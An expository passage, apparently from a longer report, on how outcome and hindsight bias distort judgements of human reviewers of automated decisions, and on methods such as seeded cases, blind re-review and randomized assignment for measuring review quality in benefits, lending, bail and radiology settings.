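A bank can check its reviewers' work as a whole by comparing approval rates. Many organisations instead examine a single decision after it has led to harm, when the examiner already knows the outcome.

Suppose the handler deciding whether to cut the benefit of the man with lung disease phones the man, hears that his sister will pay for the electricity, and approves the cut. In one version, the sister pays and the man has an ordinary winter. In another, she loses her job in January, the flat goes cold and he spends three weeks in hospital with pneumonia. The handler knew and did the same things in both versions, but in the second, his manager opens the file and asks whether he should have approved the cut.

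The manager can make two mistakes. She may think the handler should have seen a 40% chance that the sister wouldn't pay, although in December she would have put it at 5% herself. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a result was once one knows it. Or she may agree that the chance was 5% and still consider the approval a worse decision because the man fell ill. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly than when it turns out well. Some of the admiration for Stanislav Petrov may also be outcome bias, since his override happened to be right.

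Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that hindsight bias and outcome bias can act together. If the manager now thinks the danger was obvious, she will think less of the approval, and the hospital stay may lower her opinion further. A note from December that put the risk at 5% would help protect the handler against hindsight bias, but not against outcome bias.

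### The original experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage mentioned strengths and weaknesses on both sides but not who won. One group of 20 estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as fact, although only one of the four was true.

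Fischhoff asked students how likely a British victory in a war had been. Those who didn't know the outcome gave it an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. He made 24 comparisons of this kind, using this war, a riot and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The British victory produced the largest difference, so the bias was usually weaker than that example suggests.

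Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. In a Hebrew version of the task, students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution after early defeats. On a seven-point scale, those who had read that the British won gave it 5.78, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. Similarly, a manager who knows about the pneumonia may give more weight to the doctor's letter than to the phone call about the sister.

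In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They still overestimated what they would have known, so telling the manager to ignore the pneumonia may not be enough.

It is unclear how large hindsight bias is. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

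Baron and Hershey wanted to show that outcomes affect people's ratings even when hindsight can't change their estimate of the odds. They asked 20 American undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although they knew the 8% figure either way.

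Baron and Hershey ran another experiment to address the possibility that the students doubted the 8% or suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. In this one, 40 people rated decisions about money and learned that a fair roulette wheel had settled every chance event. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the safe $200 instead, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so even the result of the option he rejected influenced their ratings.

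After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet outcomes had affected those seven students' ratings. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

One explanation is that judging by results is a useful habit, and people keep doing it even when they already have all the relevant information. Another is that a patient's death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey found some support for the second explanation, but only in certain cases. For example, it fitted ratings of a physician's decision to operate but not ratings of a patient's decision to have the same operation.

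The original study had only twenty students, so *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, using plans registered in advance. Each participant saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a wider gap than in the original study. The students had rated both versions, and many said they had repeated their first answer from memory, which probably narrowed the gap between their ratings.

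Aiyer and colleagues also found the bias among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count. Their average rating was 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. But these 44 were a small minority, and most participants thought they should take the outcome into account, unlike nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked. They may have believed this, or they may have been justifying the rating they had just given. The replication used only one scenario. Because every participant learned an outcome, it also can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

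### Professionals judging professionals

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who know the work look past the outcome when they judge it. The 191 participants were Dutch physicians, mostly in emergency medicine. They read about four patients and the care each had received, which the researchers had chosen to range from excellent to poor. For each case, each physician was randomly assigned to learn that the patient had done well, to learn that the patient had done badly, or to learn nothing about the outcome. The table shows how many considered the care adequate in three of the cases.

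| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | Outcome not given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Knowing that the outcome was bad made physicians think much less of good care, while knowing that it was good hardly raised their opinion. Few physicians approved of poor care, but three times as many did so after a good outcome as when they didn't know the outcome. An organisation that judges decisions by their results can therefore blame people for sound decisions and excuse poor ones that happened to end well.

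The outcome made no significant difference in the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care. Excellent work may protect people from outcome bias, but Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome was so rare in this case that everyone recognised it as bad luck.

Hindsight bias affected the same physicians. They put the risk of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case at 14.9% if they didn't know the outcome and at 32.4% if they knew it was bad. Somebody who thinks the risk was 32% has more reason to criticise the care, so some of the fall from 84% to 44% may be due to hindsight bias, though the study can't show how much.

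Supervisors make the same mistake when they grade trainees. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam to grade six written cases (*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*). In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version of the case, but in the other he did have a clot and got worse.

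The supervisors gave the trainee's reasoning an average grade of 6.26 out of 10 when patients recovered and 5.25 when they didn't. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the same reasoning passed on average after a good outcome and failed after a bad one. The trainee had made the same omission in both versions, so the higher grade may be less accurate.

The supervisors' written comments would not have revealed the bias, because about 97% of the points concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than what happened to the patient. The supervisors found more to criticise when the case had ended badly, with an average of 2.35 negative points compared with 1.80. Grading again after writing their comments didn't change the scores. A manager who writes a careful criticism of a handler's approval may likewise believe that she has judged only his reasoning.

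Bad outcomes also affect what people want to do to staff. In *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025), 212 people read about three hospital incidents, each with an investigator's findings. The researchers varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99, 3.16 and 3.25 respectively. They also chose punitive recommendations 42 times when there was little or no harm and 67 times when the patient died.

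The increase in responsibility was small, and the outcome didn't affect how avoidable people thought the incidents were. It had a larger effect on how important they thought an investigation was, which rose from 4.09 to 4.73. This matters because an organisation that investigates only the worst outcomes will miss careless decisions that did no harm.

Forty-one participants were experts in patient safety. They held staff less responsible than the public did, and a smaller share of them recommended punishment. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without eliminating it. But the share recommending punishment rose by a similar amount in both groups. Among the experts, it rose from 14.6% (six of 41) when there was little or no harm to 24.4% (ten of 41) when the patient died. Among the public, it rose from 25% to 34%. The experts were more lenient overall, but with so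 few of them it is hard to tell whether they were any less sensitive to the outcome.

### When the AI was right and the reviewer wrong

A person who reviews an AI's output may face another problem after a mistake, because others can see what the AI recommended. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

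When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it and about 56% when the description didn't mention AI. Participants were therefore much more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had correctly disagreed with her, and at most slightly less likely if it had agreed.

Outcome bias means judging the same decision differently because it ended differently. It doesn't explain these results, because the patient was harmed in every version and only the AI's result varied. The most likely explanation is that a correct flag made the mistake look avoidable. Jurors may have thought that if software could find the bleeding, a competent radiologist should have found it too.

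Some of the extra blame may be reasonable. Unlike the outcome, the flag was available to the radiologist before she decided, and it gave her a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 45 of these along with 95 that show none. Only about a third of its flags are correct, so a radiologist who rejects one will often be right, but jurors see only a case in which the radiologist was wrong.

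When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, half of the participants held her liable. That share fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI's "no bleeding" results were wrong. Bernstein thinks that without this information, people tend to assume that AI is "magic" and gets everything right.

The order in which the radiologist works also affects how people judge her. In a follow-up by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who wrongly rejected an AI's correct flag on a brain scan. Half were told that she had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and half that she had examined it both before and after. In the first group, 74.7% thought she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 52.9% in the second.

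The researchers did not study whether two readings helped because the second radiologist did more work or because she formed her own opinion first. Her procedure is a form of independent-first review, which did not help people catch more errors in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital that adopted the procedure could therefore protect its radiologists from lawsuits without making patients safer.

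These studies involved only American-style juries, whereas German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. It repeated and extended an experiment with 2,000 Americans from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a physician who followed or rejected an AI's advice and gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

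| What the physician did | American laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For a given dose, every group gave the physician a higher average rating for following the AI than for going against it. The difference was not significant for German laypeople judging the unusual dose or German physicians judging the standard one. Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of liability need not stop physicians from using AI. The finding is less reassuring for a reviewer whose job is to disagree when necessary, since disagreeing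 with the AI may be judged more harshly than following it.

### The incentive to defer

A radiologist may end up in court for rejecting a correct AI flag, but accepting a false one usually leads to further tests for the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the brain-scan studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious for them. Patients then go through anxiety and unnecessary tests.

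A benefits handler could face a similar choice. If he overrides a refusal and the claimant turns out to have lied, he is on record as having overruled a correct decision. If he approves a wrong refusal, he is on record as agreeing with the system, and nobody will look at the case unless the claimant appeals. A handler who worries about blame will therefore need stronger doubts about a refusal before he overrides it.

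Some fear of blame might improve a reviewer's results by making him need more doubt before he overrides a decision. A reviewer who overrides too readily can introduce more errors than he corrects. But caution that comes from fear of blame depends on what will look bad later, not on whether a missed error or a wrong override would do more harm. The reviewer may therefore be most reluctant to override in the cases where a wrong refusal does the most harm.

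There is less evidence that reviewers defer for this reason. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 people who read scans remotely, 21 (32.3%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. In British interviews reported in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software to prioritize chest X-rays*, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable doing so. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, whereas the software used only one X-ray.

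Real lawsuits may also differ from these experiments. Participants read a short description and answered alone, while jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims are settled out of court, but lawyers for either side would still need to guess what a jury might decide. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could look for them.

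### The case for judging by outcomes

Outcomes can be fair evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the reviewer knew or did, as Baron and Hershey accept. They gave their participants all the relevant information so that the outcome could add nothing. But a manager may find little in a file except a signature, and a harmful result is then some evidence about whether the reviewer was careful.

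Suppose 90% of reviewers are careful and 10% are careless. Harm follows 2% of the approvals by careful reviewers and 6% of those by careless ones. If 1,000 reviewers each approve one decision, the expected results are as follows.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Careless reviewers | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| All reviewers | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

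Before the manager knows the outcome, there is a 90% chance that a given reviewer was careful. That chance falls to 75% (18 ÷ 24) if harm follows, and rises to only 90.4% (882 ÷ 976) if it doesn't. It therefore takes about 26 harmless approvals to offset the evidence from one harm. The manager is right to become more suspicious after a harm, so not all of her suspicion is bias.

But 18 of the 24 reviewers whose approvals led to harm were careful. If the office punishes all 24, it punishes those 18 and misses 94 of the 100 careless reviewers, because nothing went wrong in their cases.

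Several harms are stronger evidence of carelessness than one. Under the same assumptions, and if the cases are unrelated, a reviewer with two harms in two approvals has a 50% chance of being careful, and one with three in three has a 25% chance. Real reviewers approve many more decisions than that, so the manager has to consider how many decisions the reviewer handled and how difficult they were. A reviewer who gets all the sick claimants will see more harm than his colleagues, however careful he is.

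The outcome matters less as the manager learns more about the decision. If the handler's notes and the phone log show that he read the doctor's letter, called the man and asked about heating, she already has good evidence that he was careful, and the pneumonia adds very little to it. A supporter of judging by outcomes could reply that notes are easy to fake, and Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are especially useful when people have a motive to mislead their evaluators. For instance, a doctor who signs denials in batches may leave the same signature as one who reads each file.

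Penalties for bad outcomes can also encourage care that nobody can observe. Suppose the office fines a reviewer €1,000 each time harm follows an approval. A careful reviewer can expect to lose €20 per approval and a careless one €60, so being careful saves €40. That may be enough to make him open the file. But he can also avoid the fine by passing every difficult case to a colleague, and careful reviewers are still fined when they are unlucky.

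Outcomes are more clearly useful for learning about risk. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each card reveals something about the rest. If four more claimants end up in hospital after relatives promised to pay for their heating, the office should stop relying on such promises. The handler who trusted the first promise could still have made a reasonable decision given what he knew then.

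Even this evidence is lopsided, because managers usually learn about only some of the outcomes. A harmful approval can lead to a hospital record and a complaint, but a successful override often leaves nothing to notice. If the handler cancels the cut and the man stays well, nobody can say whether he would have fallen ill had the cut gone ahead.

Some philosophers would defend the manager even if she knew everything about the decision. They use the term "moral luck" for cases in which people seem to deserve more blame because of something they didn't control. If two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement and only one hits a pedestrian, most people blame that driver more, and the legal penalty is heavier too. On this view, the participants who held hospital staff more responsible after a death weren't necessarily making a mistake. But the Dutch supervisors were grading a trainee's diagnostic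 reasoning, and whether the patient later recovered doesn't affect how good that reasoning was.

American company law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't hold directors liable for a decision that loses money if they informed themselves properly, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The protection depends on how they decided, so in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, even though the price was well above the shares' market value.

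A similar rule for prior review would protect the handler who phoned about the heating, but not a doctor who signed denials unread, even if every denial turned out to be correct. But shareholders choose to take risks with their money and can sell their shares, while a benefit claimant can't choose another benefits office, so he has a stronger case for compensation when a reasonable decision harms him. The office could compensate him without finding that the handler did anything wrong.

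## How can the quality of review be measured?

To protect careful reviewers and find careless ones, an office can compare their decisions with what happened afterwards. But a refusal often makes it impossible to learn whether it was right. Once a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty, using "label" to mean a known result. One of its examples is bail, because a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him.

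Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test. A physician who sends a man with chest pain home without that test may never learn that he had a heart attack.

### Which mistakes stay hidden

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving or refusing each loan, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Her decision affects what the bank later learns.

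| Software recommends | Officer decides | What the bank later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approve | Whether the customer repaid |
| Approval | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refusal | Approve | Whether the customer repaid |
| Refusal | Refuse | Nothing |

A bank can't work out from its own records what share of the software's errors a loan officer catches, because it learns whether applicants repay only when it lends to them. It can count the bad loans she approved on the software's recommendation and the good loans she made against it. It can't tell how many of the recommended refusals she upheld were wrong, or how many of the applicants she turned away against the software's recommendation would have defaulted.

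The missing results also make strict officers look good. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 loans that the software has recommended, and 100 of these would end in default.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans refused | 80 | 50 |
| Good loans refused | 320 | 30 |
| Loans approved | 600 | 920 |
| Defaults among approved loans | 20 (3.3%) | 50 (5.4%) |
| Wrong decisions in total | 340 | 80 |

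The bank can see only how many loans each officer approved and how many of those customers defaulted, so it may well prefer the strict officer. Without review, 100 decisions would have been wrong. The lenient officer reduced that number by a fifth, while the strict one more than tripled it.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans when he was a graduate student. If software would have refused someone the company's loan officers had approved, he could check whether that person had repaid. He couldn't check cases where it would have lent to someone they had refused, because there was no loan and so no repayment record. He points out that the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mostly harm the applicants.

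A statistician could try to fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar files, but the officer may have seen something that isn't in the file, such as a payslip that looked forged. Then *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow the range of possible answers. The assumption also fails for applicants whom every officer refuses, because there are no similar approved applicants to compare them with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that many standard corrections ignore this.

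### Seeded cases

An office can avoid the problem of missing results by testing reviewers on cases whose right answers it knows. At many airports, software inserts images of guns, knives or explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A screener who flags the bag learns it was a test, and if the screener lets it pass, the software records a miss. A benefits office could take a correct decision, introduce an error such as a wrong leaving date, and slip the file in among a handler's ordinary cases. It would have to intercept the result before it reached a claimant. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was also a planted test case.

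Suppose a handler receives 50 seeded errors over a year and catches 30 of them. His catch rate is 60%, but luck matters a lot with so few cases. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. A colleague who catches 25 out of 50 may be just as good. Halving the width of the interval would take 200 seeded errors.

A handler who overrode every decision would catch all 50 errors, so the test also needs decisions that the office knows to be right. If he overturns 4 out of 100 of these, his wrong-override rate is 4%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 10%. If the system errs in 5% of cases and he catches 60% of those errors, his wrong-override rate must be below about 3.2% for his review to do more good than harm. The interval includes that threshold, so this test can't show whether his review is useful. Measuring the 4%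 to within one percentage point would take about 1,500 right decisions. An office with 30 handlers could give 50 to each, but it would then learn only their average rate.

More test cases don't help if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. People in the emissions experiment caught typos far more often than misapplied rules, so an office that plants mostly typos will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It could copy errors from past cases instead, but it knows only about the errors that somebody noticed.

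Seeding can also change what it is meant to measure. If 2% of real refusals are wrong and the office plants enough errors to raise that to 5%, handlers may look harder and miss a smaller share of errors, as people do when errors are more common. But a handler who would normally phone the claimant can't phone an invented one, so the test may underestimate how well he reviews real cases. Seeding also can't be used for disputed ethical decisions, because they have no agreed right answer and so no one can plant a known error.

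### Blind re-review

In blind re-review, a second person judges the original file without knowing the outcome or the first reviewer's verdict. Unlike seeded cases, these files contain the software's real errors. Ideally, the second reviewer should not see the software's recommendation either, since both reviewers might follow it.

The office should choose the files at random. If it re-examines only files that led to complaints, the second reviewer will guess that something went wrong, and nobody will look at the errors that caused no complaint. The sample should also include cases that the software never sent to a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that a single rule for sending doubtful outputs to a person flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on how Yorke set up the AI model.

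Two reviewers can also help estimate how many errors neither of them found. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 wrong decisions in a batch, the second finds 40, and 20 of these are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 30, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the errors, her 40 must be two thirds of 60:

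estimated total = 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60

Together, the two reviewers found 50 different errors out of an estimated 60, leaving about 10 that neither found. The first reviewer found 30 of the 60, an estimated catch rate of 50%, and the second's estimated rate is 67%. Somebody should first confirm that all 50 are errors, because reviewers also object to correct decisions.

The estimate assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the batch also contains 40 errors that neither reviewer could have found, because the dismissal letters were missing from the files. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100 and the catch rates only 30% and 40%. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on income and the other on addresses, because they will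 find few of the same errors.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Yorke had an AI model sort about 1,200 questions from the British Parliament by topic, using eight different set-ups. All eight gave the same answer for 908 questions, but 191 of those answers (21%) differed from the human coders' answers, some of which may themselves have been wrong. When she counted only the questions on which the set-ups agreed, the accuracy of the main one rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. An office that discards files on which its two reviewers disagree could overestimate its accuracy in the same way. Two reviewers who took the same training course may also overlook the same things, though they are probably less alike than eight set-ups of one model.

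### Comparing reviewers who receive cases at random

Review quality is easier to judge from the outcomes of hundreds of decisions than from the outcome of one, provided that reviewers receive comparable cases. An office can arrange this by assigning cases at random.

Random assignment also helps address the problem of missing results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for comparing a person's decisions with and without a computer's advice. The same calculations can be used to compare decisions with and without a reviewer. For example, a bank with 2,000 applications could let its software decide a random half alone and have an officer review the other half.

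| | Software alone | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 700 |
| Repaid | 740 | 670 |
| Defaulted | 60 | 30 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because the bank split the applications at random, each half should contain about the same number, *G*, of people who would repay a loan. The software alone wrongly refused *G* − 740 of them, and with review the bank wrongly refused *G* − 670. Adding the defaults brings the total number of wrong decisions to *G* − 680 for the software alone and *G* − 640 with review. Review therefore added 40 wrong decisions, whatever *G* is.

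The officer's review cut the default rate from 7.5% to 4.3%, but that figure leaves out the people she wrongly refused. She prevented 30 defaults and refused 70 people who would have repaid, so her review is worthwhile only if a default does more than 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The method measures the effect of review, but not her catch rate. It also assumes that having an application reviewed doesn't change how reliably a customer repays.

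Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must pay cash bail. In a random half of about 1,900 cases, the judge received a risk score with a recommendation. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the score and recommendation did not change how often the judge was wrong. Following the recommendations alone tended to produce worse decisions than the judge's, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

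Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The court's shift rotation assigned 37,855 cases to 62 judges more or less at random. The judges saw software's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and overrode it 18% of the time.

A lenient judge will usually see more released defendants miss court or get arrested again, even if she judges risk well. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. She had detained some of those people, so their results were missing. But other judges released almost everyone with low scores,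 and the researchers used the trend across judges to estimate the results for the whole group.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so. If that estimate is right, the people they detained were on average less risky than the people they released. Without random assignment, the share of judges who did worse could have been narrowed only to between 0% and 98%.

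Judges who did well overrode the software about as often as the others, so override rates would not have identified them. Years of experience didn't predict performance either. Judges who did badly in the first half of the period tended to do badly in the second half too, so the differences in performance were not just luck.

Even so, the researchers could not reliably rate individual judges. Each judge released about 500 defendants on average, so a 16% misconduct rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. That is larger than the 2.4 points by which the average judge did worse than the software. A benefits office would have the same difficulty rating any handler who had decided fewer than several hundred comparable cases.

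Comparing outcomes also requires agreement on what the reviewer is trying to achieve. The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a benefits handler can have other good reasons for an override, such as a claimant's illness. Comparing fraud rates would make a handler who overrides for those reasons look less skilled.

The two bail studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the software's unadjusted recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues made the software exactly as lenient as each judge before comparing them. Software that ranks defendants well but uses too strict a cutoff could do worse than judges in the first comparison and better in the second.

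### What reviewers learn from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers discover software's errors by themselves as results come in. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

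The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
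| First experiment: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians tended to follow the labels and to believe that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients. Those in the second experiment also believed that a drug with no effect worked.

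The physicians' own decisions made the AI's false labels look true. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. Anyone who only counted recoveries would think the AI was right, but more patients in the first group recovered only because more of them got the drug. To see this, a physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

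Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no information about the patients beyond the labels, and didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they can't show how much of the misplaced faith in the useless drug came from the AI. But the physicians saw 60 results, and when asked in the first experiment, they still rated the wrong labels as fairly reliable on average.

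By contrast, the bail judges overreacted to single results. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, the judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and did not detectably change among the stronger ones.

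Reviewers in both tasks drew the wrong lessons from results, though the tasks are too different to compare closely. Someone other than the reviewer should therefore tally the results. A table of recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label would have revealed both of the physicians' mistakes.

### Process records

To assess a single decision, a manager needs records rather than counts. The records should show what the reviewer opened, what reasons he gave, and what he knew or could have found out at the time. The office should also save the screen as the reviewer saw it, because files change. Such changes complicated the recalculation of Allegheny County's old risk scores.

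Process records are better evidence of bad review than of good review. If a doctor really spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, he can't have read the patient's file. But a handler who had a file open for four minutes may not have been reading it, especially if he knows that his manager checks the times.

An office can use seeded cases to find out which logged actions are signs of careful review. Suppose handlers who open the full employment record catch 70% of seeded errors, and those who don't catch 30%. Opening the record is then a useful sign. If both groups catch 50%, the manager can't use it to judge how carefully a handler reviewed a case.

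### Assessing one approval that ended badly

In the earlier example, the handler approved the winter benefit cut for the man with lung disease, relying on the sister's promise to pay for the electricity. The man ended up in hospital, and the office wants to know whether the handler made a mistake.

A clerk removes everything dated after the approval from the file, including the hospital's letter. He then gives the file and nine ordinary ones to an assessor from another office, so that she can't tell which case ended badly.

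The assessor first checks the automated decision and finds that the system had the facts right and applied the rules correctly, so the handler didn't miss a factual or legal error.

She then looks at what he did. According to the log, he opened the doctor's letter and the note about the prepaid meter, and spent 11 minutes on the phone with the man. He wrote that the sister would pay, with a 5% risk that she wouldn't. He didn't call the sister. The assessor notes this as a gap, because the sister might have told him she hadn't promised to pay.

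Next, she checks the handler's estimate of a 5% risk that the relative would not pay the bill. Suppose the office had records of 60 earlier cases in which a relative promised to pay a bill, and the relative failed to pay in 6 of them. That is 10%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 20%, so his estimate was optimistic but not unreasonable. A doctor who knows about the man's illness, but not what happened to him, estimates a 20% chance that a cold flat would put him in hospital. The risk of a hospital stay was therefore 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, compared with 1% using the handler's estimate.

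Finally, she considers whether he could have postponed the cut until April, when the office would have saved the same €540 with almost no danger to the man's health. If she values the harm of a long hospital stay at €20,000, a 2% risk of it is equivalent to a loss of €400, and a 1% risk to €200. Approving the cut in December made sense only if a prompt penalty was worth more than that. Some of her colleagues might think so, because a delayed penalty may be a weaker deterrent. She would have postponed the cut, and the handler's notes contain no reason for not doing so.

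She concludes that he investigated carefully and estimated the risk sensibly, but failed to consider a safer option, delaying the cut. The manager tells her about the hospital stay only after she has signed this assessment. She has no reason to change her conclusion, because at a risk of 2%, about one in 50 such approvals would lead to a hospital stay even if every handler estimated the risk correctly. Her criticism also applies to any other handler who approved a winter cut for a seriously ill claimant without considering a delay, even if the claimant stayed well.

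## What makes review work better?

An office whose reviewers miss errors can change when they see the machine's answer, what the screen shows them, how many people check each case, which cases they check, or their working conditions. Most experiments concern the first two changes, probably because researchers can redesign a screen more easily than a workplace.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

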